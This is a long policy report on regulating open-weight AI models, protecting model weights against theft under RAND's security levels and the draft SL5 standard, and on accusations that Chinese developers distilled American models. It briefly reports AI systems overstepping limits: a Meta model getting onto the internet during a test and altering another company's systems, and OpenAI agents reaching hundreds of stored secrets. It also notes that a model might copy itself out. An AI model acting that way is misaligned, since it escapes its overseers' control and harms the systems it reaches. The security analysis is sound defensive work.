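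As a partial remedy, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The act's criteria include the number of parameters, the results of capability tests and the model's reach in the European market. The Commission can presume a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That threshold works for a hosted service with customer accounts, but people who download weights from a public site needn't register with the developer.

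Designation is the better tool for a model like Kimi K2.5 because it lets officials consider what the model can do. But they will usually need to test a model first, and they may not finish until after its weights are public, as happened when CAISI tested GLM-5.2.

### What the EU excuses for open source

The EU exempts open-source models from some duties but not others. A developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. It can skip both if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

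A developer based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there. The same exemption removes this duty, so regulators may have nobody in Europe to contact.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If Moonshot published a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, EU law would require it to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure, just as it requires of the developer of a closed model, whatever the licence. The developer of a model below that threshold has no such duties, even if the model is closed, unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. Whether developers are excused from testing for dangerous abilities therefore depends on the threshold, while the exemption only excuses them from paperwork.

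Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that require large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission allows some safety restrictions, so a developer can forbid the most dangerous uses without losing the exemption. SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, so open-weight developers that cross its thresholds have to comply.

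### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

People who modify a published model are usually even less subject to the rules than its original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that would be about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, and changing a model so that it no longer refuses requests takes only a tiny fraction of that.

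Someone who modifies a model might not become a provider even if the modification adds a lot of ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put the later stages of training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's total computation. At 20 percent, these stages take a quarter as much computation as the original training (20 ÷ 80), which is below the one-third threshold. Z.ai used further training alone to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. An outsider who had done the same with a similar amount of computation would not have become a provider.

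The Commission was reasonably concerned that a low limit would impose a provider's duties on thousands of small companies that adapt models for their own customers. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a similar test. It would have made a company responsible for someone else's covered model if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune it. But both tests measure how much work goes into modifying a model, and a small amount is enough to make it more dangerous.

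SB 53 is less clear. It counts both the original training run and any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, anyone who lightly fine-tunes a model already over the threshold could become a frontier developer. That may not have been the intention, and the question matters little in practice for Chinese models while all of them are below the threshold.

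### A publisher in another country

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. This includes free models if the company supplies them in the course of business. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. On paper, a developer in Beijing with no European office can therefore have the same legal obligations as a developer in Paris. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

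If the developer has no money, staff or property in Europe, the Commission would probably need a Chinese court to enforce the fine, and courts seldom enforce another country's regulatory penalties. The developer could also state clearly that its model is not for use in the EU. The guidelines then treat a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans as the provider. Regulators can reach that company, but it had no part in the decision to publish the weights.

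A US state has a harder task reaching foreign developers, because an American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection to the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against the British manufacturer of the machine that hurt him. The manufacturer had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. A developer that posts weights on an international website could similarly argue that it did not target California. That argument might fail, because in 2025 the federal appeals court that covers California took a broader view of when courts there can hear cases against online companies that knowingly deal with people in the state.

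Some Chinese developers clearly do business in the United States. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services. Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* reports that the delivery company DoorDash sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, and that DeepSeek's share of AI use on the software platform Vercel rose from 1 percent in April 2026 to 23 percent in June. But a model's popularity doesn't by itself show that its developer does business in the country, because an American company can run downloaded weights on its own machines without paying or contacting the developer.

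The size threshold makes much of this irrelevant in California. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but even a Chinese developer with an office in San Francisco would have no obligations under the act if it had never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes that the US government test open and closed models alike and ban any that fail. He would enforce the ban through the companies that distribute and host the models. American law can't easily reach a developer in Beijing, but it can reach Hugging Face, where people get the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose machines many of them use. He argues that a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't use them.

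The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that under a ban legitimate American users would lose access while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. Both predictions are plausible, so the value of a ban depends on whom it is meant to stop. It would keep a careless company from building a dangerous model into its products and would hinder an unskilled criminal. But a foreign intelligence service could get the file from a Chinese website and run it on its own machines. MacCarthy accepts that offshore developers and data centres are the real limit on a ban, and he looks to cooperation with China to deal with them.

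### The unpublished White House framework

No published official document confirms the press reports that the federal testing programme leaves out Chinese open-weight models. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't mention open weights or Chinese developers.

The order limits the voluntary reviews to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Unlike SB 53, the order sets no threshold for training computation, so it doesn't exclude models that needed less computation to train. As worded, the order could have covered a Chinese open-weight model that did well enough on the test.

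The exclusion seems to come from the framework that officials later wrote under the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites multiple people briefed on the August meetings as saying that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

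The reports are consistent and probably right, although they may rely on some of the same people. They describe an exemption for open-weight models in general, which benefits Chinese developers because they publish so many. The exemption may not last, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models to the rules.

The exemption matters most for American developers that plan to publish, such as Meta. MacCarthy describes how a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports are correct, that decision exempts the new model from the programme, even though nobody will be able to withdraw it if it has the same fault.

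### Proposals in Washington and Beijing

Members of Congress have proposed dealing with Chinese models mostly by restricting what Americans can do with them. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, which could have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would generally bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. Neither bill would have required a Chinese developer to test a model or delay its release. Another bill, from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have required government evaluation before deployment, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

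Only the Chinese government can easily stop a Chinese developer from publishing model weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and then for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against focusing only on the call for open source, because Chinese policy has long required both development and security, even when they conflict.

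Earlier that month, Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The article's sources said officials were considering a stricter review before release. If it found sensitive technology in a model, the developer might have to delay publication or block certain users, such as foreign entities. Officials feared adversaries could turn openly shared technology against China.

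On October 16, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

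The second condition makes the draft much more relevant to Chinese developers than California's law. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk counts three other Chinese models above the threshold. Z.ai and DeepSeek had no models above it, though their next ones might well be. A parameter threshold is easy to check but also easy to avoid, since a developer can build a slightly smaller model. The top-ten condition is harder to avoid but much vaguer, because the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use and rankings differ.

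Accounts of the draft differ on whether the controls cover only models trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety. The Straits Times describes them as covering models trained on such data that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. If so, a developer might escape the licence by leaving the data out of training. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control, which is closer to ChinaTalk's account.

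It is also unclear whether publishing weights would count as exporting them. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the government has promised simplified procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. If every open-weight release got one, the draft would change little. But the ministries immediately began requiring exporters to register affected technologies, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15.

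If Beijing did refuse licences, it could do more to keep powerful weights private than any law in California or Brussels. But American and European officials would have no say in which models it held back, and might not like its reasons. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the need to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure, but the draft is also meant to protect Chinese technology from competitors, and it would still let foreign customers use the models through an API. China could therefore restrict a harmless model because its design is valuable and license a dangerous one.

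### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace size thresholds for models with a spending threshold for companies. In their example, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would extend to all its risky activities, including how it vets employees and guards its research secrets.

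This would fix part of the size problem. A company that spends billions couldn't escape the rules by training an efficient model or relying on extra computation after training, so GPT-5 and o3-mini would both be covered. Spending also changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators find it easier to understand. Meta and Alibaba would almost certainly qualify, whether or not they published a given model.

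But the proposal leaves out small companies to spare them the cost of compliance. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million. That figure excludes research, staff and failed experiments, so DeepSeek's annual spending must have been far higher, but it suggests that a company might approach the frontier on less than $1 billion a year. A lower threshold would cover more open-weight developers but also burden more start-ups. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, but most of its duties apply only to companies that exceed both the computation threshold and $500 million in revenue. A law that covered companies exceeding either threshold would leave fewer gaps.

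A spending threshold would also apply to open and closed models alike, unless legislators wrote in an exemption. It wouldn't cover most people who modify published models, because fine-tuning costs so little.

Basing the rules on a developer's research spending does nothing about jurisdiction and could make that problem worse. Outsiders can estimate the training computation of a published model from its design and the size of its training data, as Epoch does. But a regulator in California would need to see a private Beijing company's accounts to find out what the company spent on research last year.

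## How well are closed weights protected against theft?

A developer that follows every security rule can still have its weights stolen. The few public estimates place the leading companies near the middle of a five-level security scale. A developer at that level can keep out most criminals, but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service. Reported thefts of weights are rare, though a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide the theft.

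### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and lists 38 "attack vectors", or routes that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It cites public evidence that most of these have been used in real attacks. For a few, it relies on experts who said that such attacks had happened in secret.

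| Category | Routes | Examples of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software has a flaw that its maker hasn't fixed or doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Someone tricks an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | The system that checks who may enter has a hidden backdoor |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Staff forget a second, less protected copy of the weights |
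| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine-learning software has a flaw, or outsiders copy a model through its answers |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Spies tap a cable or pick up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | An intruder plants a device or breaks in |
| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier delivers compromised equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Spies bribe an employee or get one of their own hired |

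Only 15 of the 38 routes fall into the first four categories, which cover ordinary digital security. A company with excellent software defences could still lose its model to a bribed technician. RAND warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. A small oversight can be enough to let attackers in. Attackers got into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

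The experts also scored how feasible each route would be for different attackers. The scores refer to a single operation, so they understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the defender, but a company that has stopped several attacks still can't assume it will stop the next.

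### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money, staff and existing access. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe what a defender needs against each class, and each level includes all the measures of the lower ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures it adds |
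|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access controls, login with a second proof of identity, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
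| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover theft by insiders. A company at SL2 may be well defended against outsiders while dozens of its own staff could copy the model. RAND's main remedy is to let researchers use the weights only through software that allows a few operations, so they can study or run the model without being able to copy the whole file.

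Reaching SL4 requires much bigger changes. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes of attacker, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those routes. States also collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, which is why RAND calls for so many independent layers of security. At this level, a defender can no longer trust ordinary software to enforce the important restrictions and has to build them into hardware.

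The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. The levels are therefore informed judgements about what should work, and there is little evidence to settle these disagreements because states rarely reveal their best operations. In 2024, RAND believed that nobody could yet reach SL5.

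### Where the leading developers stand

Outsiders have to rely on people with industry contacts to learn how secure the developers are. Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She is well placed to know, because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the companies on security. But she said that the figures were her own estimate and that nobody had published them. She also has a reason to stress the problem, because her organisation exists to solve it.

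*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gave a similar estimate, describing security at frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but didn't explain how it reached this conclusion. The agreement makes the two estimates only slightly more credible, since both may reflect the same conversations within a small field.

Developers' claims about particular measures are easier to check than an overall rating. According to the essay, Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that it allows only approved programs to run and limits how much data can leave its systems. Both resemble SL4 measures, but Anthropic enforces the data limit through its network, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. Anthropic has also published a roadmap showing how far its security is from where it wants to be in about a year. Less is publicly known about OpenAI, although it seems to be taking similar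 steps. A company with a few SL4 measures isn't at SL4, since a thief can use any route that is still open.

Fuller disclosure might not solve this, because one of RAND's SL4 measures is to keep sensitive details of the security system secret. The best-protected company could therefore be one of the hardest for the public to assess. Independent inspectors who can see the details and publish only a conclusion would help more than longer company reports.

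SL3 may also offer less protection now than it did when RAND defined it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. If that is even roughly right, installing updates once a week, which was quick in 2022, is now slow. Criminal groups with strong AI models may be able to do things that only states could do in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but they have to fix all the important ones because an attacker needs only a few.

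The essay's main concern is models that companies use internally. These include copies without trained refusals, which researchers need for testing, and copies trained to have more dangerous abilities. A thief wouldn't have to remove any safeguards from them. If an internal model is riskier than a company's best public one, the essay recommends that the company protect it against at least the state-backed groups that SL4 covers.

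### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of the requirements for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with a state's infrastructure and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

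To stop such an attacker, the draft calls for cutting the developer's most sensitive network off from the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", even more isolated systems that each occupy a single site. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could write programs there interactively. Visitors would need an escort, and even cleared staff would have to work in pairs. The chips would decrypt data only internally, so an attacker who took over the surrounding computer still couldn't read the weights.

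The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if they do much of the work before deciding. The secure areas need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings that block radio signals, and a developer can't easily add these to a finished data centre. Chip makers take years to design new security features, and customers have to ask for them before the design is final. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the neighbouring processor for some protections that SL5 would place in the AI chip itself. Companies also need time to vet staff, and may need the government's help to do it well enough.

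SL5 would suit some models much better than others. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A network with no outside connections can't directly serve millions of customers. RAND said that combining SL5 with a commercial service would take more research, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether a model could still answer requests at all under SL5. A developer might have to keep its most capable model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one.

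According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the security might arrive just as companies need it or a year too late. The security is also voluntary. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can catch a well-trained spy and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

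### Slowing down the file

A model's weights are much larger than most secrets, which gives the defender an advantage. A thief who copies them over a network needs

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes, the times are:

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes |
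| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 3.5 years |

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the weights in one night. At 10 megabits per second, the security team would have almost two weeks to notice, and at 100 kilobits per second the model would be obsolete long before the copying finished. The six-month test in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have worked out to about 700 kilobits per second for this model.

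Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a cap on everything that leaves an enclave, so that it still works if every other defence has failed unnoticed. They don't give a figure because the right one depends on the model's size and on how long the developer thinks it must hold out.

A cap on outgoing data must also leave room for customers' answers. A token of English text takes up about 4.5 bytes, so a 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry roughly 280,000 tokens per second, which is a lot for a research team but perhaps not for a popular chatbot. After about 310 billion tokens, a service has sent as much data as the 1.4-terabyte weights file contains. A cap that allowed this traffic would also have let the weights out over the same period if a thief had managed to use the whole connection.

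The draft standard acknowledges that the method works only if a model is much larger than the output that must cross the boundary. It suggests reducing the output, for instance by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and almost free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different cases, because a cap disrupts a mass-market product much more than an internal research model.

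Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. GLM-5.2's published weights are 1.51 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and would take 14 days to send at 10 megabits per second. A thief able to compress them to 4 bits per parameter first would need three and a half days, though the model would lose some accuracy. A network cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so the developer still needs guards and searches. The cap may also force the developer to move its own large files between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

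### Known leaks and break-ins

The best-known leaks of model weights happened without a break-in at the developer. Meta sent its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and by March someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. According to RAND, one or perhaps both of these models were among the best of their time. Both leaks show the weakness of letting vetted recipients download weights, which is that every recipient must keep its copy secure.

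Other reported breaches exposed information about models or let people use them, but no weights were reported stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model and, later that month, the source code of its Claude Code program. In April a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the Anthropic incidents as signs of a low standard of security at the company. That may be fair, but Anthropic could end the group's access to Mythos Preview, whereas it could not have stopped a thief who had the weights from running the model.

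An AI system can also be the intruder. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also got into some of OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. "Secrets" usually means passwords and keys, which a thief would want in order to reach the weights. The SL5 draft notes that a model might try to copy itself out. Many of the draft's defences against spies would help prevent this, but it leaves measures designed for this danger to later versions.

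In April 2026, senators sent letters to nine AI companies. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) says the letters asked whether each company could prevent Chinese actors from stealing its models and whether it would tell the government about a security threat. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) also quotes a question about how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to the weights. But nationality is a crude guide to risk. Thiergart points out that the industry depends on foreign researchers it couldn't replace, and spies can also bribe or threaten Americans.

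On September 30, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a single theft could wipe out the American lead in AI. Few cases of stolen weights are known, Alper adds in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation. A full answer to Khanna could be the best evidence yet on how well the weights are protected, since data on failed attempts would show how often the defences have been tested. But a letter from one representative doesn't compel the companies to reply.

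### What the lack of reports is worth

Few reports could mean few thefts, or thefts that nobody has noticed or admitted. How much the silence should reassure people depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. If *p* is the probability of a theft before considering the lack of reports, and *d* is the probability that a theft would have become public, then

probability of a theft, given no report = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

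Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain model has been stolen, and no theft has been publicly reported. If nine in ten thefts become public, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to about 2 percent, but if only one in ten does, it should lower it only to about 18 percent.

*d* is probably high for leakers and boastful hackers, because they tend to post or sell what they take, but it is probably low for states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years. Victims also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and California requires developers to report a theft of weights only in narrow circumstances.

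The US government may not be watching closely either. Former officials told a House hearing in July 2026 that foreign spies now target AI companies and that American counterintelligence had fallen behind, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme for AI, as it has for quantum technology. The witnesses' testimony is informed opinion about the threat, not evidence that anybody has stolen weights.

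Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies have not benefited from a large theft. Their best models have stayed roughly half a year behind, and American developers accuse them of training on the outputs of American models, which would be odd if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service could keep a stolen model for its own use without sharing it with companies. It seems reasonable to conclude that no recent frontier model has leaked widely, but it is much less certain that no government has a secret copy.

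### A stolen copy and a published one

When a developer publishes a model, criminals get it, but so do hospitals, researchers and security companies. Everyone knows it is available, and government institutes can test it. If someone steals a model secretly, only the thief benefits, and potential victims don't know they may need to defend themselves.

A state that stole a model's weights would usually want to keep them to itself, because sharing them would help rivals and might reveal how its spies got in. For most people, theft by a state is therefore less dangerous than publication, since far fewer people can misuse the model. It could be more dangerous for the state's particular targets, because the state is highly skilled and has plenty of computing power.

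A criminal group could sell copies of stolen weights or threaten to post them unless the developer paid. An activist might post them on principle, which would have the same effect as a release by the developer, except that defenders would have no time to prepare. A state that stole weights might also fail to keep its copy secure. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

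A stolen model also loses its value quickly. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a thief has a better model than the open ones for only about that long after its release, and perhaps longer after an unusual jump in capability like Mythos Preview's. A model is therefore most valuable to steal before its release, which strengthens the case for protecting internal models first.

### Stealing the recipe

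A thief could also take the knowledge of how to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design choices that make training more efficient or models better. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years behind the leader's, or three halvings, would need eight times as much computation for the same result. Theft couldn't always close that whole gap, because many of the improvements were public, but the secret ones might save a rival years of work.

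This knowledge is harder to protect than weights. It is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An important idea may fit in a few lines of code, so capping outgoing data doesn't protect it. An engineer can accidentally reveal it at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways it can leak. The people they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could easily exploit human contacts and careless procedures. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which shows how much one employee can take without accessing any weights.

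RAND mainly proposes protecting know-how through compartmentalisation, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. Its five levels of "insight security" correspond to the same five classes of attacker. The first two are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. The third adds separate networks, formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect insider threats. At the fourth and fifth, a company might have to put researchers in shielded buildings and restrict their travel and conversations, possibly with government help. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its know-how if it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights.

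The stricter levels could slow down the research they protect, because people improve their methods partly by discussing them. Developers may find that harder to accept than guarding a file. The harm from a leak also comes more slowly, since whoever gets the know-how still needs chips, data and months of training to turn it into a model. But the owner of that new model is free to publish its weights.

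## Can a model's capability be copied while its weights stay closed?

A developer can copy part of a closed model's ability by collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them, a method called distillation. The developer needs only enough access to send a very large number of requests, not the weights or the other company's research secrets. American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers have done this on an industrial scale. Much of that probably happened, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

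### Training on another model's answers

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The copying developer writes prompts about the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and saves the good answers. It then fine-tunes the student on them. For every token in a saved answer, the student gives some probability *p* to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

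loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens in the teacher's answers

A token contributes 2.3 to this average if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

A developer copying a model can collect its reasoning and grades as well as its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed response, and to grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades to train a student model, which attempts a task many times while training reinforces the attempts that score best.

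A project to copy a model's capability can be quite small. A Reuters article in Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba.

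But they started with a model that Alibaba had already built. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He says distillation helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, but a new flagship model also needs a large pretraining run and the computing power for it. A rough calculation supports him. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million suspicious exchanges. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totaled 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

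The student is therefore a different model, with its own weights and often a different size and design. It may come close to the teacher at programming and be much worse at subjects its developer never asked the teacher about. The teacher's developer can't correct the student or switch it off.

Much distillation is permitted, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule for anyone without its permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese competitor that trains on Claude's answers may violate both the restriction on access and the rule against training competing models.

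### The accusations

Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to hide those efforts.

Later that month, Anthropic published figures on three companies that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

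| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says about it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Sought reasoning, grading and censored versions of answers on political subjects |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Sought coding, tool use and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Sought coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026 |

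DeepSeek, the best known of the four, accounts for less than 1 percent of the February total. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a company learned, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may help more than millions of repetitive ones.

The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. The distillers often use resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

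In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

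Anthropic's count had risen to nearly 200 million exchanges by then, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

### Replies and independent evidence

Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February post when TechInformed covered it. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim about Kimi K3 "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. At a July meeting with American counterparts, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no definite commitment.

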